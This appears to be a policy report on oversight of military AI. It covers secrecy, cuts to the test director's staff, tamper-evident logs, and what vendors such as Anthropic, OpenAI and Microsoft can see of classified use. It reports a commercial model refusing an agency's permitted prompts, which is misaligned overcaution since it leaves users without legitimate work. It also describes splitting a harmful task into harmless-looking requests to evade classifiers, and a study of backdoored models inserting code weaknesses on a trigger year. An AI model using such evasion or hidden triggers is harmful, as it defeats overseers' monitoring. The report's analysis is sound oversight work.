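An analyst who noticed the problem could write a summary that hides the source. The statement "15 of the 90 launchers were decoys" would let the owner correct the precision estimate but not the training data. A list of the 15 sites would let the owner correct both, but if American aircraft suddenly stopped attacking decoys, the enemy might suspect a leak and change phones.

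The analyst could also ask for a drone to photograph other decoys of the same kind, which would provide evidence at the secret level. In the Second World War, the Allies similarly sent reconnaissance aircraft over convoys they had already located by breaking codes, so that the enemy would think the aircraft had found them. Requesting a drone works only if the analyst knows that a model needs correcting.

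### What each overseer may see

| Overseer | What it may see | When | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational test agencies | Data from the tests they run, within their staff's clearances | Mainly before fielding, and in later tests | Little, since their reports go to their service and the test director |
| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | All Department records the director considers necessary for the job | Before and after fielding | An unclassified yearly report |
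| DoD Inspector General | Most Department records, though the secretary can block some inquiries | Usually after a complaint or suspected problem | A full report, a redacted one or only a title |
| GAO | Records needed for an audit, with disputes over intelligence | Usually when Congress asks | A public report, often after a security review |
| Congressional defence committees | What the law requires the Department to report, and what they can obtain on request | At legal deadlines or on request | Unclassified findings |
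| Allies | What the United States marks as releasable to them | When it decides to share | Only what their agreements with it allow |
| The public | Official releases, leaks and its own evidence | Sometimes years later | Most of what it finds, though leakers risk prosecution |

The test director has the broadest legal right to evidence. The U.S. Code's *Title 10* also lets the director send observers to any operational test and speak to the secretary of defense without anyone's approval. The services must report their test results to the director promptly. But the law defines operational testing as field tests under realistic combat conditions, so it is less clear whether the right covers logs from real combat. The director must also know what to request. In the decoy example, nothing in the model's file would lead the director to ask for an intercepted phone call.

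The services' operational test agencies are separate from the programme offices but are part of the same service. They may test the launcher model thoroughly against known decoys without ever seeing the intelligence on the decoys it encountered in war.

The DoD Inspector General's publications vary widely in how much the public can read. A 2024 report on the Department's AI office has only a few details blacked out. Inspectors had planned to examine how the office developed and bought AI, but they narrowed the work to strategy and policy after finding that key documents were overdue, and they did not assess whether any model worked. The public can read only the title of *Evaluation of a Classified program FY 24-1* (2025), and the title does not show whether the programme uses AI.

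Holding office gives members of Congress access to classified information, but their staff need clearances. For the most sensitive special access programmes, the secretary can waive the normal reports and inform only the chair and the senior opposition member of each defence committee. Those members may then have few or no expert staff they can discuss a model's error rate with.

Allies may use the same software without seeing the same failure reports. NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System in 2025. American analysts might find a fault in a shared component and mark their report "NOFORN", which bars all foreign readers. NATO staff could then keep relying on the component until someone wrote a version of the report they were allowed to read.

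The public often does not know which systems exist. GAO notes that other federal agencies submit inventories of their AI uses, but the Department is exempt. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues that this lack of basic information shields military AI from the public and legislators.

Secrecy also explains why public databases of AI incidents hold few military cases. These databases rely mostly on news reports, so somebody must first learn of the harm, connect it with an AI system and be willing to tell a journalist. The people who know most could lose their clearance or go to prison for talking to one. Even the strike in Minab, which journalists investigated for months, is hard to label as an AI incident, because outsiders cannot establish what the software contributed.

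Some entries on military AI in incident monitors do not describe failures. The OECD's *Pentagon Removes Public Access to Weapons Testing Reports Over AI-Driven Security Risks* (2026) records the Pentagon's decision to withdraw weapons testing reports from public view because adversaries might analyse them with AI. The number of military entries is therefore a poor guide to how often military AI fails.

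### Lack of access and lack of staff

The test director kept the same legal right to records in May 2025 but had far fewer staff to read them. Secretary Hegseth ordered the office to eliminate redundant work and work that no law required. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office's authorised civilian positions fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30. The office had grown to 45 positions by September 2025, according to Defense News, and a table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the same total for January 2026.

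The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell too, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Even so, the number of programmes per authorised position rose from 2.1 before the cuts to 3.8 at the later staffing level. Remaining staff told GAO that they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. The recovery was uneven. The cyber team was back to 9 of its 10 positions by January 2026, while the team for land and expeditionary warfare had 5 of 19. The office also abolished a directorate whose work included emerging technologies.

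Even with enough people, the office would face other obstacles. GAO found that reductions in secure workspace made it harder to oversee classified programmes. An official with the clearance, the need to know and the legal right to read a file still needs a secure room to open it in. Staff also lost access to test data for about two months because work stopped on a support contract, a problem unrelated to secrecy.

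GAO found no case of a fielded weapon having an undetected fault because of the cuts, and noted that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing or been cancelled. But in February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route to fielding, and its staff feared that the services might use such routes to avoid tests.

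GAO made no formal recommendations in that report, but it suggested that Congress consider whether to explicitly require oversight of fast-track and classified programmes, whether the director has enough authority over staffing, and whether the office needs more secure workspace and a data repository owned by the Department. The Department supplied only technical comments on the report. It had responded in more detail to 13 recommendations on test policy that GAO made in December 2025. According to GAO, the Department accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote in an August letter that the Department had not yet addressed any of the 13 (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

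The Responsible AI Division, a smaller office within the Department's AI office, has a similar staffing problem. It is supposed to build trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring, but Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that only three of its ten authorised positions were filled in February 2026. Officials thought the division was unlikely to fill the rest while it was being restructured, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

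Both articles describe GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report. GAO asked ten parts of the Department about one AI use each, out of at least 378 in total. Seven said that someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. GAO warned that the survey was too small to represent the whole Department. The answers date from the summer of 2025 and describe intentions, so they do not show that anyone monitored the seven systems.

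Some of the problems in the survey concern access. The Marine Corps said that the Department's tools for responsible AI were not available in the classified environment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a news site's summary of the audit. Adding staff would not solve this problem, because someone would first have to install and approve the tools there.

The Department's working council on responsible AI could have spread solutions, but it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. GAO recommended that the Department adopt a charter defining the council's duties and how often it meets, and that it act on the division's staffing. The Department agreed to both recommendations by email, but they were still open in late October. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI staffing and cooperation.

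The division's position may also limit its independence. In August 2025, the Department made its AI office report to the under secretary for research and engineering (Congressional Research Service, *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*, 2025). The stated aim was to speed up adoption. The under secretary's organisation also owns GenAI.mil, so one official now oversees both the platform and the people who are supposed to promote its responsible use.

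### The case for secrecy

Published failure rates can show an enemy how to deceive a system. Suppose a detector finds 80 percent of vehicles under one kind of camouflage net and 30 percent under another. If an enemy does not know this and splits 100 vehicles evenly between them, the detector finds 55. If the enemy reads the figures and puts every vehicle under the second kind, the detector finds 30.

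Documents that are harmless on their own can also be revealing when read together. On 30 July 2026, the test director's office removed the links to 25 years of unclassified annual reports from its website. An official said that adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). This is plausible because current models can compare thousands of pages far faster than a team of analysts. Military staff and others with a Department access card could still use the collection, so the people most likely to repair a weapon kept their access.

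However, the removal probably gave little protection. An enemy may have copied the reports years ago, and the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, found that anyone with the web addresses could still open the files on 17 August. POGO then republished them. A voter or a new congressional aide would now find the reports harder to locate on the Department's site. POGO also argues that the removal appears to break federal law, which requires the Department to post its mandatory reports to Congress on a public website.

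Officials can also cite security to withhold embarrassing information. The test office had kept a report off its website once before. Tom Christie, its director from 2001 to 2005, told the Center for Public Integrity that the thinking then was "why advertise that our weapons don't work". He favoured putting the reports back online and pointed out that the law already allowed a classified version for sensitive details.

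The case for secrecy is much stronger for some details than for others. An enemy who learns which type of net defeats a detector can use that knowledge the next day. Learning the overall precision of a model that the Department has already replaced would help the enemy less, although the new model may share some of the old one's weaknesses if it was trained on the same images. An overseer could also publish whether a system met its required accuracy without stating the conditions in which it failed.

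### Remedies with a record of use

Evaluators from outside the Department can examine secret systems if they have clearances. For years, the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation, provided the test director with independent analysts and managed the Department's raw test data. Another section of the U.S. Code bars a company that helped develop a weapon from setting the criteria for its operational test. The institute had no product to defend, but it depended on the Department as its customer. Hegseth's order ended contractor support within seven days, which caused the two-month loss of data. Congress has since required the Department to request enough money for such support.

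A trusted agent such as the institute could also hold the test images that developers may not see under the Department's manual, and run each new version of a model on the same set. A repository inside the Department, which GAO suggested Congress consider, would remain after a contract ended. But the organisation under evaluation would then control the evidence, unless only the test director could change or delete it.

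Armed forces already publish accounts of accidents with sensitive details removed. After a serious crash, the US Air Force normally conducts two investigations. A safety board promises witnesses confidentiality so that they speak openly, and its full report stays inside the military. A separate accident board collects evidence that the Air Force can release and publishes its findings. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for civil aviation since 1976 and removes names from pilots' accounts of near misses before publishing them.

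A similar summary of the decoy case might read: "An image model mistook inflatable decoys for launchers. The error lasted four months because the evidence was on another network." Other units could learn from this without knowing the country, the satellite or the intercepted phone. If only one such strike had happened that year, the enemy might still recognise it, so the publisher could wait and release several cases together. Outsiders reading a summary also cannot check whether the military removed a detail for security or to protect someone's reputation.

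Classified annexes let an overseer publish its conclusions while restricting the supporting evidence. They work only if the public part contains a real conclusion, and officials can narrow the public part by using restrictions weaker than classification. The law used to require an unclassified version of the test director's report only if the original was classified, so an original marked "controlled unclassified" could stay out of public view. Congress changed the law in 2022 to require a version free of any such controls.

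Tamper-evident logs can show later readers whether someone has altered a secret record. A computer calculates a hash, a short string of characters, from each record and the previous record's hash. Changing one record changes every hash after it. The owner can publish the latest hash each day while keeping the records secret, provided each record includes a long random number. Without that number, an enemy could guess the text of a short record and check the guess against the hash.

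This method is already in civilian use. The company Surety has published hashes of its customers' documents in The New York Times since the 1990s, and web browsers rely on similar public logs to detect fraudulent security certificates. Those logs arrange hashes in a tree, so someone can prove that one record belongs to a log of a million by revealing about 20 hashes and none of the other records. A military owner could use the same design to show an inspector the file on one strike without revealing the others.

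If Central Command had published such a hash on the morning of the Minab strike, investigators could now check whether anyone had since changed the target's database entry or the record of what Maven displayed. An owner could still delete a record, but anyone allowed to inspect the log would see the gap. The hash could not show whether the entry was accurate when an officer made it, and it would not force anyone to open the log. Under the 2009 executive order on classification, automatic declassification generally came only after 25 years.

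## What can the company that built the model see?

A company that offers its model over the internet can usually see much of what customers do with it, because the model runs on computers the company controls. When the same company supplies a model for a classified network, it may learn almost nothing about how people use it, even though it knows the model better than anyone else.

### Ordinary cloud customers

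Suppose an insurance company uses a cloud model to summarise claims. Each claim goes to a data centre, where the model summarises it. The vendor can record which account sent the request, the time, and the full text of the claim and the summary. Contracts limit what the vendor may do with these records. Vendors commonly promise business customers that they will not train models on their text and will delete it after a set period, such as 30 days. For some customers, they agree not to store the text at all.

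Vendors use this access to detect misuse. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, according to *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in a lawsuit brought by Claude's developer, Anthropic. In February 2026, Anthropic said it had shut down Chinese Communist Party-sponsored cyberattacks that tried to abuse Claude.

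The same records can reveal faults. If the model confuses the day and the month on one type of form, hundreds of users may correct it in their next message, and the vendor can search for those corrections. But the vendor rarely learns what happened afterwards, such as whether the insurer paid the wrong amount.

The builder cannot see how some customers use its model, even ordinary ones. Amazon's Bedrock service offers models from several companies, and Amazon tells customers that those companies cannot see their prompts.

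### Three military arrangements

| Arrangement | What the builder can see | What the builder can change |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed copy on a government-secured network, run by a contractor | Only what the military or the contractor reports | The next version |
| A cloud service that the vendor runs inside a classified environment | Cleared staff may see prompts and alerts, but the rest of the company sees little | Filters and models, if the military lets the vendor install them |
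| A model on a device, such as a drone | Only data that the owner recovers and shares | The next version, once someone updates the device |

When a model is deployed as a fixed copy, the contractor that supplies it may see more than the company that built it. Palantir, for example, supplied Claude on the Department's classified networks. Depending on Palantir's contract, it might be able to read logs that Anthropic cannot.

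When a model runs on a device, the builder depends on whoever recovers the device for information about how the model was used. If anyone can download the model, the builder may not know who is using it. In 2024, researchers linked to the Chinese army described a military chatbot they had built on Meta's Llama model. Meta's terms prohibited military use at the time, but the researchers had their own copy, so Meta had no server logs that could have revealed the breach.

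### What Anthropic could see of Claude

The best evidence about the first arrangement comes from Anthropic's dispute with the Department. Since March 2025, the Department has used partners' platforms to access Claude Gov, a family of models that Anthropic built for national security work.

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with a federal appeals court in April, quotes a sworn declaration that the company has no "ongoing access" to models once they support military operations. Anthropic cannot operate or read monitoring systems for those models, and it lacks "direct visibility into how the model is being used". It can influence a model only before the Department deploys it.

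According to the California order, Claude Gov includes a safeguard that records risk scores for prompts. Anthropic cannot read the scores and the safeguard cannot block anything, so the scores are useful only if someone on the government's side reads them. A deployed model does not change on its own, and Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. To correct a fault, Anthropic must train a new model, which cloud providers and the Department test before it replaces the old one.

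The court concluded that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks" backdoor access. Anthropic had an interest in denying that it could interfere, but the government had just as strong an interest in proving otherwise and offered no evidence against the company's account.

Anthropic therefore had no technical way to enforce its terms, which prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. It could not have detected either use. When American forces used Claude in the Iran campaign, Anthropic had no logs of its own from which it could determine what the model had contributed.

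A vendor without logs can still learn of faults from complaints. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Once Anthropic became aware of this, it worked with its partners and the agency to fix the problem. Refusals are easy to notice and give users a reason to complain, but users might not notice an answer that is fluent but wrong.

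A vendor can also ask how customers use its model, but Anthropic's experience may discourage others from doing so. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that, according to media accounts in the court record, Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Michael thought the question raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. The Pentagon still cited the question as one reason for treating Anthropic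 as a security risk.

### Two rulings on the same company

In autumn 2025, the Department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. In March 2026, Secretary Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, which let the Department exclude it from military contracts and subcontracts.

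Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during combat, that the model could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

On 27 August, the California court struck down one designation. By then, the government had backed away from its claim about backdoor access. It had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings people cannot readily inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, which had publicly criticised the Department. The judge found the designation was unlawful retaliation for this criticism. She also noted that many defence suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update undetected.

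On 25 September, a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rested on a 2018 law with a broader definition of supply chain risk. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic did not persuade the majority by stating that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority reasoned that the Department cannot rely on models "trapped in amber", and that Anthropic influences how Claude behaves whenever it trains a replacement. The majority also held that the law does not require a bad motive.

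The rulings differ mainly over the law, not over what Anthropic can do to a deployed model. The majority is right about new versions, since a vendor can train a model to refuse certain tasks. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. According to the facts in the California case, Anthropic could not shut down a deployed model remotely. A more likely problem is that a new version would refuse a request, as the commercial model did at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

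Tests before deployment would catch many such refusals, but could miss behaviour that appears only in rare conditions. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained models to write safe code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That description also fits rival models, so it does not explain why the Department should exclude only Anthropic.

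Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers intentionally subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three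 major cases since 2018.

### The terms OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work in late February, as the Department broke with Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only service with a safety stack (the filters, classifiers and other safeguards around a model) that OpenAI controls. Engineers with security clearances will help the government, and cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop". OpenAI says these arrangements will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its three red lines, which prohibit mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

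OpenAI contrasts this arrangement with that of laboratories that rely mainly on usage policies. The criticism is fair for Claude Gov's enforcement after deployment, when Anthropic had only its contract, although Anthropic had also trained the model to be safer. Just after OpenAI, a competitor, won a Pentagon deal, Amodei called its safety layer "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff, which the California order quotes.

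OpenAI published the contract's wording on permitted uses but described the safeguards without quoting the contract, so outsiders cannot tell which prompts the cleared staff may read, how long the service keeps prompts, or whether the Department can refuse access. OpenAI's stated remedy for a breach is to terminate the contract, which it could do only if it discovered the breach.

According to press reports from spring 2026, Google accepted less control. Its agreement for classified work reportedly requires it to help change the model's safety filters at the government's request and gives it no right to veto lawful operations. Google could learn something about how the model is used from these requests. For example, if the Department asked Google to stop blocking questions about explosives, the company would learn that staff were asking such questions, but not why.

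Before the deal became public, hundreds of Google employees signed a letter urging the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified work. They argued that harmful uses could otherwise occur without employees knowing about them or being able to stop them. Anthropic's sworn account of Claude Gov supports the concern that employees wouldn't know, at least for a fixed copy of the model. If Google ran the service itself, its cleared staff might be able to see more.

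### What a classifier could detect

A classifier is a program, often a smaller AI model, that reads prompts and answers and estimates whether they break a rule. OpenAI's classifiers could in principle check everything that passes through the service, including uploaded documents.

Suppose the service handles a million requests a month, and 100 of them break the terms. A classifier that catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest would raise about 1,090 alerts, 90 of them real. Cleared staff would need about 180 hours a month to check them at ten minutes each, which is feasible for a small team. But the classifier would do much worse on breaches that look like ordinary work.

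| Request | Ordinary use | Use that might break the terms | What the text may not reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match two lists of names and addresses | A pay office removes duplicate records | An agency links purchased data to track Americans | Where the lists came from and who is on them |
| Rank 40 sites by military value | A planner prepares options for a commander | Another program sends the top site straight to a weapon | Whether a person makes the decision |
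| Correct code that keeps an object in the centre of a picture | A rescue drone follows a lifeboat | An attack drone follows a person without an operator | Which device will run the code |

An agent can make a harmful task harder to detect by splitting it into a dozen requests that each look harmless. A classifier that examines the requests together is more likely to detect the task than one that checks each separately, but only if they all pass through the same vendor's service.

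Running the model only in the cloud rules out some uses, such as steering a drone after its radio link fails. OpenAI argues that its agreement could not permit fully autonomous weapons, because these would require a model on the device. But a cloud model could choose a target before launch, and other software could pass the coordinates to the weapon. OpenAI might see the ranked list of targets but not whether an officer reviewed it.

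Whether a use complies with the contract also depends on facts outside the conversation. The contract bars OpenAI's system from independently directing autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". A reviewer applying that clause has to know which weapon is involved and which rules cover it. An amendment of 2 March prohibits anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance, but users rarely state their intentions in a prompt.

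Other limits are much easier to check. The Department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. OpenAI could check this from the list of organisations with accounts, without reading any prompts, if that list is complete and OpenAI's staff can see it.

### What cleared staff can tell their colleagues

Suppose a cleared OpenAI researcher finds a month of prompts in which a military unit seems to be tracking Americans. The researcher could discuss them only with people who have the right clearance and a need to know. A company cleared for classified work must normally have some cleared senior managers, so at least one executive might be allowed to hear the details. The company's other leaders, its outside lawyers and most of its safety team probably would not be.

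The researcher could ask officials to approve an unclassified summary, but those officials might belong to the organisation responsible for the breach. The researcher could also complain to the Department's Inspector General, who can investigate classified matters. Without an approved summary, the company's board might have to decide whether to end a large contract based on a colleague's statement that there was "a serious problem". If the Department disputed this, the company might be unable to present its evidence in open court.

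Secrecy also makes the safeguards harder to improve. Developers without clearances could write a new classifier for cleared staff to install, but they may not know what to correct, because the prompts the old classifier missed cannot easily leave the secret network.

Faults are easier to report than breaches because staff can often separate a fault from the operation where they found it. For example, if a model mixes up two formats for map coordinates, a cleared engineer can invent an example with coordinates in the middle of an ocean. Developers can then reproduce and correct the mistake without learning where the unit was operating. This will not work if the fault appears only with a secret sensor or with details the engineer has to remove.

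### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's dealings with the Israeli military show that a vendor can miss a major use of its services even when those services run in its own commercial data centres. In May 2025, after employee protests, the company said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud and AI technology to harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

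In August 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. According to leaked documents, servers in the Netherlands held about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to roughly 200 million hours of audio, though not all of it necessarily belonged to Unit 8200. The journalists also interviewed people at Microsoft and in Israeli intelligence.

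Microsoft then commissioned a second review with an outside law firm. On 25 September, its president, Brad Smith, announced that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft relied on its own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and did not open the customer's files. Microsoft disabled some of the storage and AI services used by a unit within the ministry.

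Even a business record such as a bill for 11,500 terabytes can give the company a reason to ask what a military intelligence agency is storing, though it doesn't show that the files contain phone calls. Microsoft presumably held much of this evidence before August, but it examined the records again only after journalists told it what to look for.

Some Microsoft employees may have known more than the company's leaders did. The Guardian reported that executives were worried that staff in Israel had not been fully open about what they knew of Unit 8200's work. OpenAI's plan to rely on cleared staff carries a similar risk, because employees who work closely with a military customer may become reluctant to report that customer.

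Microsoft's decision came too late to recover the data. According to The Guardian, Unit 8200 had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. A company with a fixed copy of its model running on a secret network would not have even these billing records unless the contractor shared them.

### The case for access and the fear of a veto

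Vendors have two main reasons to want to see how armed forces use their models. The first is that they know how the models fail and can retrain them. In a January 2026 email to the Department, quoted in the California order, Amodei said that Anthropic's proposed limits came from its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Without records from the field, that knowledge comes mostly from civilian use and tests. The second is that vendors want to enforce their terms, and a prohibition has little force if nobody can detect a breach.

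Armed forces have good reasons to refuse the company full access to their prompts. Prompts can reveal a planned attack, a source or a gap in what the staff know. A company that stored prompts from several commands in one place would be an attractive target for foreign spies. Even with full access, the company would be judging its own product.

Officials fear interference as well as leaks. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a red line. Anthropic denies asking for any role in approving operational decisions. If Michael's account is accurate, the objection is understandable, because a commander under attack may not have time to call a company.

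Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of an essential system. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer raised a related concern at the May hearing, warning of a "very real prospect of new red lines". Anthropic's lawyer replied that the government can simply stop doing business with a vendor it does not trust.

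A contract can give the vendor access without control, though much of this dispute treats the two as the same. The Department could give cleared vendor staff read-only access to logs, with no ability to change or stop the model. The vendor would influence future versions whether or not it saw the logs, but if it didn't see them, it would have to train the next version without knowing where the last one failed.

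Read-only access could still create some pressure. A company that knows how a unit uses its model may object, withdraw from the contract or face protests from its own staff, as Microsoft did. Armed forces that want to avoid this could keep the logs to themselves and send the company only error counts and invented examples that reproduce the errors. The company could then correct the faults the military had found, but it could not look for faults the military had missed or check whether anyone had broken its terms.
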